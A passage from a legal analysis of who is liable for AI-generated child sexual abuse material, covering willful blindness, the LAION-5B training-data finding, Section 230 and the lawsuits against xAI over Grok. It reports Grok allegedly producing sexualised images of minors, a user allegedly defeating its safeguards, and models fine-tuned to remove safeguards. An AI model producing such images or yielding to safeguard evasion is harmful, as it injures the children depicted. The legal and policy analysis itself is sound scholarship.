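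The *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not. Unlike the test in *Global-Tech*, the code does not require the person to have avoided learning the truth, so it covers a defendant who is aware of the high probability and simply carries on. It also expressly protects a defendant who honestly believes otherwise, which *Global-Tech* does not. The table applies both rules to a developer that trains a model on images from the web, some of which are in fact CSAM.

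| What the developer thinks and does | Its state of mind about the CSAM |
|---|---|
| Never considers the possibility, though a reasonable developer would | Negligence |
| Sees a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | Recklessness |
| Thinks it highly probable and goes ahead without checking | Knowledge under the Model Penal Code, but probably not willful blindness under *Global-Tech* |
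| Thinks it highly probable and cancels a scan so as not to find out | Knowledge under the code and willful blindness under *Global-Tech* |

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Courts rarely define "high probability". Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, is nearly certain that the code's drafters meant more than 50 percent, but doubts that most judges who use the phrase realise this. Courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. *Global-Tech* seems to require an affirmative step, such as destroying documents or telling someone not to ask. The Seventh Circuit has accepted a purely mental step, in which the defendant suppresses his normal curiosity, although a 2015 panel of that court was sceptical. The panel thought that failing to ask questions might count if it was unnatural or violated a duty.

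People can also have good reasons for not looking. A defence lawyer who doubts a client's story may have a professional obligation not to investigate it, yet *Global-Tech*, read literally, would cover that lawyer. Simons would at least require a culpable reason for staying ignorant. He thinks the doctrine is justifiable in principle but wants courts to narrow it, or stop using it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly.

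### Training data and the LAION-5B finding

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, published by the nonprofit LAION. Stability AI funded its development, and the Stable Diffusion image models were trained on parts of it. In December 2023, a Stanford Internet Observatory study of the list, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

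404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that Thiel took links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the list for images similar to the confirmed ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images themselves.

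The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries. A developer that looked at 10,000 entries chosen at random would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding none of them, so a clean spot check would have been almost no evidence that the list was free of such images. LAION could have used Thiel's method before it published the list, though Thiel called even his own total a significant undercount, partly because the hash lists are incomplete.

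People's knowledge before the study varied. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and seven months later a LAION engineer answered that the link was dead and the team had removed it. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023. But Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM without finding any. Anyone who sincerely believed, on that basis, that the list was clean would have a defence under the Model Penal Code.

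On this record LAION comes close to meeting the first part of the *Global-Tech* test, because an engineer who cannot vouch for a filter applied to five billion links probably suspects that something got through. The second part is much harder to meet because LAION did build filters, and building a poor filter is different from avoiding the truth. Thiel's criticism that LAION appeared to have consulted no child safety experts and did "not nearly enough" is an accusation of negligence.

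The developers that used LAION's lists had not compiled them, but they too could have checked what was in them. Google's Imagen team audited an earlier list, LAION-400M, found pornography and racist slurs, and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it had used that list only for a research model it never released. A developer that skipped any such audit before December 2023 was arguably negligent and perhaps reckless, but without some sign that it had deliberately avoided finding out, it was probably not willfully blind.

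Publication made it harder for developers to claim ignorance. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. A developer that read this and kept an unchecked copy could hardly deny a high probability that it contained CSAM, and its failure to run a hash check would look deliberate. Orrick's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024) notes that knowing possession is a federal crime. It is less clear whether someone knowingly possesses illegal files if they know that a few among billions are illegal but not which ones. 404 Media reported that there was no precedent on who is responsible when a scraping tool gathers illegal images, and that the legal status of links to them was uncertain.

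Knowing about the abuse images in a dataset proves less about what a distributor knew of the finished model. Thiel thought that the images probably influenced the models' outputs, but that a model could also produce CSAM by combining what it had learned about sex and about children. Evidence of actual misuse is a better indication of what a distributor knew. A 2024 case study of the child safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI, reported that adapted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making CSAM in dark-web abuse communities.

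According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs in a 2026 class action have added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that it released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the model's training data included CSAM. They will need evidence of what Stability AI's own staff knew or avoided learning before the release, which came more than a year before Thiel's study. The 2021 chat is evidence about LAION, and funding a project does not prove knowledge of its contents. In 2023 Stability AI said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of the list and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5.

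### Untested models, unscanned uploads and missing logs

A developer that never tests its model for illegal output can still have good reason to believe the model can produce it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image models on separate sets of pictures, one of blond people and one of people in glasses. The models could then produce blond people in glasses, even though the training data contained no examples. The paper also cites an experiment that used glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. After researchers removed 94 percent of the pictures of children from the training data, the model could still depict children wearing glasses. A developer that trains on both adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children therefore has good reason to believe that its model can combine them.

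Willful blindness is still a weak argument against this developer. A charge of aiding and abetting concerns a user's later crime, and the model's capability is only part of the evidence. Simons notes that courts have applied the doctrine to existing circumstances, such as drugs in a suitcase, not to the results of a defendant's conduct. The developer also has an unusually good reason not to test the model, since the test itself may be illegal.

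A host that never scans uploads may be sure that some of its many thousands of files are illegal without believing that any particular one is. In the hypothetical case, the hobbyist's description mentions only adults, so it gives the host little reason to suspect that file. A host that responds slowly to complaints about a file is careless. It would be willfully blind if its managers strongly suspected the file was illegal and told moderators not to open the complaints. Pentalpha similarly kept its lawyer from learning that it had copied a competitor's product.

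When an operator has no logs, its reason for not keeping them and the timing of that decision matter most. Suppose one operator has promised since its launch not to store prompts, because its customers value privacy. Another turns off logging a week after staff report that one account keeps uploading photographs of schoolchildren and asking for nudes. Only the second operator suspects a particular user and has acted to avoid confirming that suspicion. It fits the two-part test better than the other examples, except perhaps the developer that cancels a scan.

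### Knowledge without purpose

Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose. In *Global-Tech*, Pentalpha clearly wanted Sunbeam to sell the fryers, and only knowledge of the patent was missing. In AI cases, purpose is usually what's missing, because a supplier may know a good deal about misuse while nothing shows that it wants the misuse. The companies in *Taamneh* and *Cox* knew that some customers were breaking the law, and they still won. If a prosecutor proves only that an operator was willfully blind, the operator is in roughly the same position as Cox.

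The doctrine therefore matters most for offences that require only knowledge, such as possessing CSAM. Avoidance may also help indirectly, as evidence of what a company wanted. Backpage's cap on the alerts it sent to NCMEC was part of the government's case that the company meant to promote prostitution. Kennedy similarly argued in his dissent that a jury can infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to get rid of the evidence, without any special doctrine. But a company may also avoid knowledge to save money, which is consistent with indifference.

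### The incentive not to look

A company that checks for illegal content may acquire both knowledge of it and legal duties. NCMEC told 404 Media that US online services must report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it but have no duty to search for it. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* warns AI companies that inspecting prompts, uploads and outputs can trigger the reporting duty. In many places, hosts must also remove illegal files they know about. In Germany, even banning a criminal use in the terms of use can be evidence that a developer foresaw the crime.

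Internal tests also produce documents, so a company that never investigates leaves prosecutors and plaintiffs with less evidence. According to Just Security, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew about the defect and put savings first. The jury acquitted Ford, but the theory depended on what people inside the company had learned.

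A developer can have a strong financial incentive not to check its training data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scan costs $1 million and has a 90 percent chance of finding CSAM, after which the developer must spend $20 million to clean the data and retrain the model. The expected cost of scanning is $19 million. Without a scan, the developer pays $100 million if an outsider discovers the problem and a court holds the developer liable, and nothing otherwise. Not scanning is therefore cheaper if the chance of both is below 19 percent. The chance will often be that low when the law requires proof of what the developer privately believed and of a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

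Two academics who spoke to 404 Media believed companies do behave this way. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University said "Companies just don't want to know", and Bryce Westlake, who studies online child exploitation, thought they kept quiet because they had no solution. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and there is some evidence against them. Many of the AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025 concerned material that companies had found in training data. Some companies evidently do look, out of conscience, concern for their reputation or fear of a scandal, but we can't tell from the reports how many others chose not to.

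### When the test is itself a crime

Money is the main obstacle to checking training data, because US law lets developers compare files with lists of hashes. Checking what a model can produce is harder. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault, but a successful test for CSAM would create CSAM. Orrick explains that federal law covers images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, as well as obscene images of children in any medium, and that no real child need exist. The Seventh Circuit's August 2026 ruling on private possession at home probably offers little protection to a company that makes such images at work.

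Under US law, according to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement may generate CSAM to test a model. Even NCMEC, which lawfully holds real abuse images, may not generate it. Police forces might lack the money or technical skill to run these tests. Developers therefore either test with harmless stand-ins, like the glasses, or avoid the subject. A stand-in can show that a model combines two concepts, but not whether a filter will stop the prompts offenders actually write. Methods that audit a model without generating images may eventually reduce the problem.

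Britain has chosen to authorise people to test AI models for illegal content. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for CSAM, and so could not verify their own safeguards. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government create, by regulations, a defence for testers authorised by a minister. The defence extends to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and related harms such as advice on grooming. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Act protects no testers until a minister has made the regulations and authorised those testers.

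The closest US equivalent is at the state level. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but a state cannot protect a tester from federal prosecution. A company cannot do so either. Some researchers want developers to promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) acknowledges that such promises cover civil claims, not crimes.

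### Safe harbours and duties to look

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that test under set conditions. According to Newser, she draws a comparison with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department moved to protect good-faith researchers in 2022 after major Russian hacks. The comparison is reasonable, since in both fields the law deterred careful testers more than attackers. But testing for CSAM creates harmful material, which a security test need not do, and testers may suffer trauma from seeing it. That favours the proposal by Kale and colleagues to limit such tests to vetted institutions working under secure conditions.

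A safe harbour also removes only the risk of prosecution for running the test. The developer still learns the result, and a victim's lawyer could later use it to prove knowledge. Congress could keep test results out of court, but a developer might then test, find a serious fault and release the model anyway. A better rule would protect results only where the developer fixes the fault or withholds the model. Even then, a company that prefers not to know could decline to test.

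A duty to look deals with that company directly and would also change how older doctrines apply. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an omission can support criminal liability where the law imposes a duty to act, and the Seventh Circuit's sceptical panel treated breach of a duty as a possible substitute for active avoidance. A developer with a duty to scan its training data could no longer argue that it had merely failed to investigate.

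Parliament has taken a milder approach to the new offence, in the same Act, of supplying tools made or adapted to create CSAM. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in August, a supplier can escape conviction by proving that it did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was. Suppliers do not have to search, but they cannot rely on ignorance once there are warning signs.

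The case for a duty to check is strongest for training data. Hash matching is lawful, the party that chose the data pays for it, and the search does not intrude on users' private files. The duty would have to require reasonable checks rather than a perfect result, because hash lists contain only known images. For model outputs, a duty to check would require developers to commit a crime unless a safe harbour were in place first.

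Requiring companies to search or keep users' prompts and uploads raises more difficult problems. If the US government compels a company to search its customers' files, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. The constitutional limits on searches would then apply, and a guilty user could get the evidence excluded. A duty to keep every prompt would also reduce the privacy of the many people who have done nothing wrong. A narrower rule would require an operator to investigate specific warnings and preserve the relevant records.

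## Does the company that runs the model share the user's liability?

In the hypothetical case, the user is the main offender whether the image comes from a home computer or an operator's website. Prosecutors have already brought a home-computer case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the Seventh Circuit's August opinion in that case, which concerns private possession. In October 2023 Meta told NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-made abuse images and had explained how he made them with Stable Diffusion. The government alleges that Anderegg made hundreds of abuse images of young children by running a modified version of the model on his own laptop.

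Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16, and possessing them. He challenged the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that protects the possession of obscene material at home. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed states to punish possession of sexual images of real children to protect the victims, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real child. It argued that such images still help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images, and make it harder to prosecute offenders who possess real ones. The Seventh Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that a lower court could not overrule it. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance.

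The ruling gives users only limited protection, because it left the charges of production, distribution and transfer in place. It gives operators almost none, because the right in *Stanley* depends on the privacy of the home and, as the panel noted, gives nobody else a right to supply the material. An operator that generates an obscene image on its servers and sends it to a customer is trading in obscene material.

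### Who makes a generated image?

The user types a sentence and uploads a photograph on the operator's website, and the operator's servers generate the image. If the operator merely assists the user, a US prosecutor generally has to prove that it wanted the crime to succeed. If the operator itself produces or distributes the image, the prosecutor only has to prove that it did so knowingly. A prosecutor who can't prove that the operator wanted the crime to succeed might therefore still win by proving that it knowingly produced or distributed the image.

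Copyright law offers one precedent. In 2008 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled on a service that let Cablevision's customers record television programmes on the company's servers. It held that the customers made the copies, because they chose the programme and pressed the button, and the company's machines carried out their commands automatically. An operator of an image model could make the same argument about its users.

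The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a video recorder gives the customer back the programme it received, while an image model adds something that wasn't there. In the hypothetical case, the photograph of the girl is lawful when the user uploads it and becomes illegal only when the operator's model replaces her clothes with a naked body. It is therefore natural to call the operator a maker of the image, perhaps jointly with the user. This argument is less convincing if the user uploads an existing abuse image and asks the model only to sharpen it.

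### Section 230

An operator that loses this argument may still try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This is why the victim of a defamatory post usually has to sue the person who wrote it. But the service gets no protection for content that it created or developed, even "in part".

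Courts decide whether a service helped to develop content by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content illegal. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required subscribers to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they wanted in a flatmate. The court held that the site had helped to develop these answers, which might violate housing discrimination law. The site remained protected for what subscribers wrote in a blank comments box, because it had neither asked for nor encouraged anything illegal there.

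An operator would compare its prompt box to that comments box. The user supplies the photograph and the illegal idea, and millions of people use the same box for lawful requests. The operator could add that a model's output comes from other people's words and pictures. Henderson and colleagues concede that AI systems can act as conduits for speech in their training data. Protection is also practical, since a company that could be sued over any bad output may block a lot of lawful speech to be safe.

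On the other side, Henderson and colleagues point out that models generate new content and generally don't copy any particular work. The Roommates court also gave an example that closely fits image editing. If a user writes that somebody did not steal a painting and the website deletes "not", the site has turned an innocent message into a libel and loses its protection. A model that removes a child's clothes from an innocent photograph makes the same kind of change. Unlike the user in the court's example, the model's user asked for the change and so contributed to it, but the statute allows for more than one creator. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content, though his remark isn't binding.

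For sexual images, the case against protection is much stronger than the case for it. The case against is less clear for text, where a chatbot may repeat a newspaper's false accusation. Henderson and colleagues therefore analyse systems that only quote their sources separately from those that write their own answers, and argue that the outcome depends on such design details.

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated images. Two well-known AI cases did not address Section 230. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment when a mother sued it over her son's suicide, and in 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI under ordinary defamation law. A 2023 Senate bill would have expressly excluded generative AI from Section 230, but Congress never passed it.

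### The March class action against xAI

The first rulings may come from the litigation over Grok. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns, trains the model and runs it on its own servers, so it is both developer and operator. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee sued xAI in California on 16 March 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Annika Martin, Vanessa Baehr-Jones and other lawyers signed, alleges that a man known to one of them used Grok to turn photographs from a school dance, a yearbook and a beach into nude images. He then traded images of her in Telegram groups for sexual material showing other minors. Police arrested him in December 2025.

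Police told one girl's mother that he had reached xAI's technology through another app on his phone, rather than through Grok's own app or website. The plaintiffs allege "on information and belief", a phrase used in US pleadings for claims a party believes but cannot yet prove, that the app's maker had bought access to Grok and that xAI's servers generated every image. They reason that xAI has never published the model, so any app that offers it must send requests to xAI's servers. If they are right, xAI generated the images even though the user went through another company's app.

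The plaintiffs will need better evidence about this app. They cite xAI's announcement of a programming interface for Grok's image and video tools and its list of business customers. But that announcement came on 28 January 2026, about a month after the arrest, so it cannot show what arrangement existed when the man made the images.

In their first three claims, the plaintiffs allege that xAI itself knowingly produced, distributed and possessed CSAM. These claims rest on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child abuse offences sue for damages. None of the 13 claims is for aiding and abetting, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove purpose, the requirement that defeated Mexico's claim against the gunmakers. A victim can recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, so a class of 1,000 people could claim $150 million without proving anyone's individual losses. At one point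 in the complaint, the plaintiffs ask for $150,000 per violation, which would be far more for a victim with thousands of images.

A fourth federal claim alleges that xAI knowingly benefited from a sex trafficking venture. It looks like the weakest of the four, because trafficking law concerns commercial sex acts and nobody made these girls perform one. The remaining claims, under state law, include negligence, defective design, public nuisance and the unauthorised use of a person's image. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk's xAI sued again* (2026) lists similar claims in earlier suits against xAI, along with failure to warn and defamation.

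### What did xAI know?

The claims under Masha's Law depend on what xAI knew. Much of the public evidence concerns the last days of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, when users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The complaint cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample, and it counted as "sexualised" some pictures of people in swimwear, which may not be CSAM. On 1 January an xAI engineer replied publicly to a user who had raised the problem of images of children. A few days later xAI limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers.

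But the man in Tennessee made his images before his arrest in late December, so little of this shows what xAI knew when its servers allegedly generated them. The plaintiffs also cite posts in which Grok's account acknowledged altering pictures of children, but the model writes that account's replies, so an apology there is poor evidence of what any employee knew.

The earlier evidence is more useful to the plaintiffs. xAI advertised a "spicy" mode in 2025, and its published instructions for Grok in November were to assume good intent and not to infer from the words "teenage" or "girl" that a person was underage. The complaint also cites a September 2025 *Business Insider* article about workers who reviewed explicit material for Grok. If those workers saw abuse images and told managers, the plaintiffs would be much closer to showing actual knowledge.

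The plaintiffs also argue that xAI must have known because a model that can depict naked adults cannot be prevented from depicting naked children. The experiments with blond people and glasses support the idea that models combine concepts, but "cannot be prevented" is too strong. The complaint itself describes classifiers that inspect an image before the user sees it, and these can stop many illegal outputs even if they miss some. For the claims of negligence and defective design, the plaintiffs need to show that xAI left out reasonable precautions, not that prevention was impossible. They allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard precautions.

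### The July amendment and the August suit

In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint to bring in Stability AI and add two victims. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says that Jane Doe 4's stepfather used a photograph of her at 11 to generate roughly 7,000 sexual images with Grok. A classmate's adult relative used a photograph of Jane Doe 5 at 14, taken at her school graduation.

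Jane Doe 4's case could provide stronger evidence of knowledge, because xAI sent NCMEC a report about the stepfather in February. According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs allege that this report contained only the original, innocent photograph, and that xAI did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have identified him. The published accounts don't show whether xAI kept generating images for his account after it had reason to report him. If it did, it would have had the specific knowledge about a particular user that the platforms lacked in *Taamneh*.

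The reporting failure may also matter separately, because a company's duty to report doesn't depend on who created the image. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that Twitter had been too slow to report CSAM to NCMEC.

The plaintiffs also allege that the stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* attributes this to the plaintiffs' lawyer, who was relaying what police had told Jane Doe 4, so it is not firsthand evidence. If the plaintiffs can prove it, it would weaken xAI's best argument on causation, which is that he would have made the same images elsewhere.

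On 26 August, a different plaintiff, who had been filmed being abused as a small child, brought another proposed class action against xAI. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on recordings of her abuse, generated new images of her and then used Grok's outputs as further training data. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* reports that she wants a court to make xAI destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* reports that, according to her complaint, hash values from the known recordings have appeared in Grok's deepfakes on X.

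A newly generated picture would not normally share a hash with an old one, so the alleged match would be better evidence that somebody had posted the original on X. The plaintiff connects such posts to the model by pointing to terms of service that treat posts on X as training material. That makes it plausible that some CSAM reached the training data but doesn't prove it, since xAI may have filtered the posts first.

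### How Section 230 affects the claims

On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued as well. Oregon accuses SpaceX and its affiliates of breaking the state's consumer law by misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). This claim largely avoids the dispute over who made the images, because it concerns the company's own statements about safety. The table shows how much Section 230 is likely to matter for each type of claim.

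| Claim against an operator | Likely effect of Section 230 |
|---|---|
| Federal prosecution | None, because the statute exempts federal criminal law |
| Damages under Masha's Law | Potentially decisive if a court treats the image as the user's content, since courts have mostly confined the criminal exemption to prosecutions |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | None if the company's own conduct broke the trafficking statute, otherwise the same as for Masha's Law |
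| Use of a person's image under state law | Potentially decisive in California, where the Ninth Circuit limits the exemption for intellectual property to federal rights |
| Defective design | Uncertain, because a court may treat the design as the company's own conduct |
| Misleading consumers about safety | Little |

The reported rulings in the Grok cases so far concern procedure, not whether xAI is liable for what Grok generated. Adult women filed their own class action in January. They allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't filter sexual material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. xAI tried to make them disclose their names, but Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge refused, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. xAI then failed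 to get the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

### xAI's argument that the user is responsible

xAI has gone to court with the opposite theory. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, reports that it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, in a Texas federal court on 14 July. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and broke its terms of service. It wants damages and a permanent injunction. The suit is apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own model's output.

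xAI also wants Harwood to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that the company relies on an indemnity clause, a promise by users to reimburse it for certain losses. In its complaint xAI says that its rules forbid undressing real people and sexualising children. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests.

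These numbers are some evidence that xAI does not want the abuse, which would help it against a charge of aiding, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the reports contained. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to NCMEC, more than 90 percent of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information. If that rate applied to all 73,604 reports, fewer than 7,400 would have been useful to investigators.

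A user's responsibility for defeating a safeguard does not by itself rule out the company's liability. Civil law routinely holds two parties liable for one injury, such as a thief and the security firm that left the door open. The company is right that a person who sets out to defeat a safeguard is more culpable than a company that built an imperfect one. In some cases the user's actions could break the chain of causation, if no reasonable precaution would have stopped him. But the company's argument fits badly with the allegation that Grok complied with requests that other models refused, because users would then have had little need to defeat a safeguard.

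Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, generally favours holding users responsible for what they do online. But he objects that xAI is suing a man for using the tool in a way the company had enabled. Musk himself had joined in the bikini trend. That is embarrassing for xAI, but a joke about an adult's picture is weak evidence of a wish to produce CSAM.

Regulators have treated both the company and the user as responsible. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, the D.C. Attorney General's Office describes a letter from 35 attorneys general that asked xAI to remove the illegal images and act against the users who made them. Minnesota has gone further and banned providing tools that make such images. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that in September a judge refused xAI's request to block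 the law.

### What terms of use and indemnities can shift

A contract binds the people who agree to it. The girl in the hypothetical case never agreed to the operator's terms, so those terms cannot stop her from suing the operator. An indemnity only lets the operator try to recover from the user any damages it pays her.

Such a promise is worth no more than the user can pay. Harwood faces criminal charges, and Jane Doe 4's stepfather killed himself soon after police charged him. Few individuals could cover even one award of $150,000 plus legal fees, so in practice the operator would bear most of the loss.

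An indemnity is also least reliable when the operator most needs it. If the user is solely to blame, xAI should owe the victims nothing, and the clause would cover little beyond xAI's legal costs. A court that orders xAI to pay substantial damages will probably have found that xAI itself did something wrong. Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract says so specifically and conspicuously. California law voids an indemnity for a future act that the protected party knows is unlawful when doing it. A finding that xAI knowingly produced CSAM would therefore seriously weaken its claim against the user.

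The operator must also show that the user accepted the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that, in a separate privacy suit, a California federal judge refused to enforce the clause requiring users to sue in Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. Harwood could make the same objection to the indemnity, although the Texas court doesn't have to follow a California ruling and he may have seen different screens.

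However, the terms can apply to some victims, because a victim may have an account too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI sued her in Texas, claiming she broke terms she had signed that required her to bring her case there. Such a clause doesn't remove the company's liability, but it can make suing more expensive for the victim.

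Indemnities work better between companies. If xAI did sell access to its model to the app's owner in the Tennessee case, the contract could require the owner to screen prompts, buy insurance and reimburse xAI for claims. A business may have the money to reimburse xAI, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. The victim could still sue xAI directly.

### Criminal complicity

No contract can transfer criminal liability, and prosecutors have begun to investigate the companies themselves. In February 2026 Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices in an investigation that included suspected complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM. French law is less favourable to an operator than US law on intent, because an accomplice must knowingly help with the offence but need not share the offender's aim. France's highest court confirmed this in 2021 in a case about the cement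 company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. Unlike German law, French law can also punish the company itself.

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, applied the idea of aiding to violence when he opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman had used ChatGPT beforehand, and Uthmeier argued that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. The comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element to prove. A person who advises a gunman may intend to help him, but under US law a company's intent generally has to come from its employees and agents, and quite possibly no employee read the conversation before the shooting.

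## Who answers for a fine-tuned model: the fine-tuner or the original developer?

In the hypothetical case, the developer removed much of the sexual material from its training data, and the hobbyist then trained the model on pornography. The hobbyist's liability depends mostly on what they adapted the model for, and the developer may still be liable for its own carelessness even though the hobbyist changed the model.

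The clearest cases involve models with no plausible lawful use. If someone trains an add-on to produce sexual images of a particular girl and gives it to others, that help is as specific as the help Backpage's staff gave advertisers, and a prosecutor can infer purpose from the add-on itself. The fine-tuner may also be directly liable for possessing illegal training images or making sample pictures to show that the add-on works.

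Most adapted models are harder to judge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some users want such models for violent fiction or security research, and others are tired of refusals. An unrestricted model will also help criminals, but after *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, knowing that unidentified strangers will misuse a product is not enough for aiding and abetting under US law. The same reasoning protects a hobbyist who adapts a model for adult pornography. German law is stricter for fine-tuners, since it places liability for aiding mainly on whoever modified the model last.

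A model's name and description don't reliably show its purpose. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the distribution platforms CivitAI and Hugging Face for words often used as code for abusive material, such as "teen", "young" and "petite", and found more than 26,000 models. They caution that one such word in a name is not a clear sign of anything. Their list also included "realistic" and "girl", so the total must include many lawful models. A court would want better evidence, such as the training images, the samples on the model's page, or the fine-tuner's answers to users who asked for help.

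Even a clearly guilty fine-tuner may be anonymous or have no money. A victim will then turn to the developer, who will probably reply first that someone else changed the model.

### Rules that count computing power

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, who is normally its developer. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵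 arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Few hobbyists will come near these thresholds. As an invented example, suppose the original model took 9 × 10²³ operations to train, making the threshold 3 × 10²³. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 95 years to reach it, while a hobbyist may need only a day or two to adapt an image model. The developer therefore remains the provider of the original model, and the hobbyist is not a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as letting people build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

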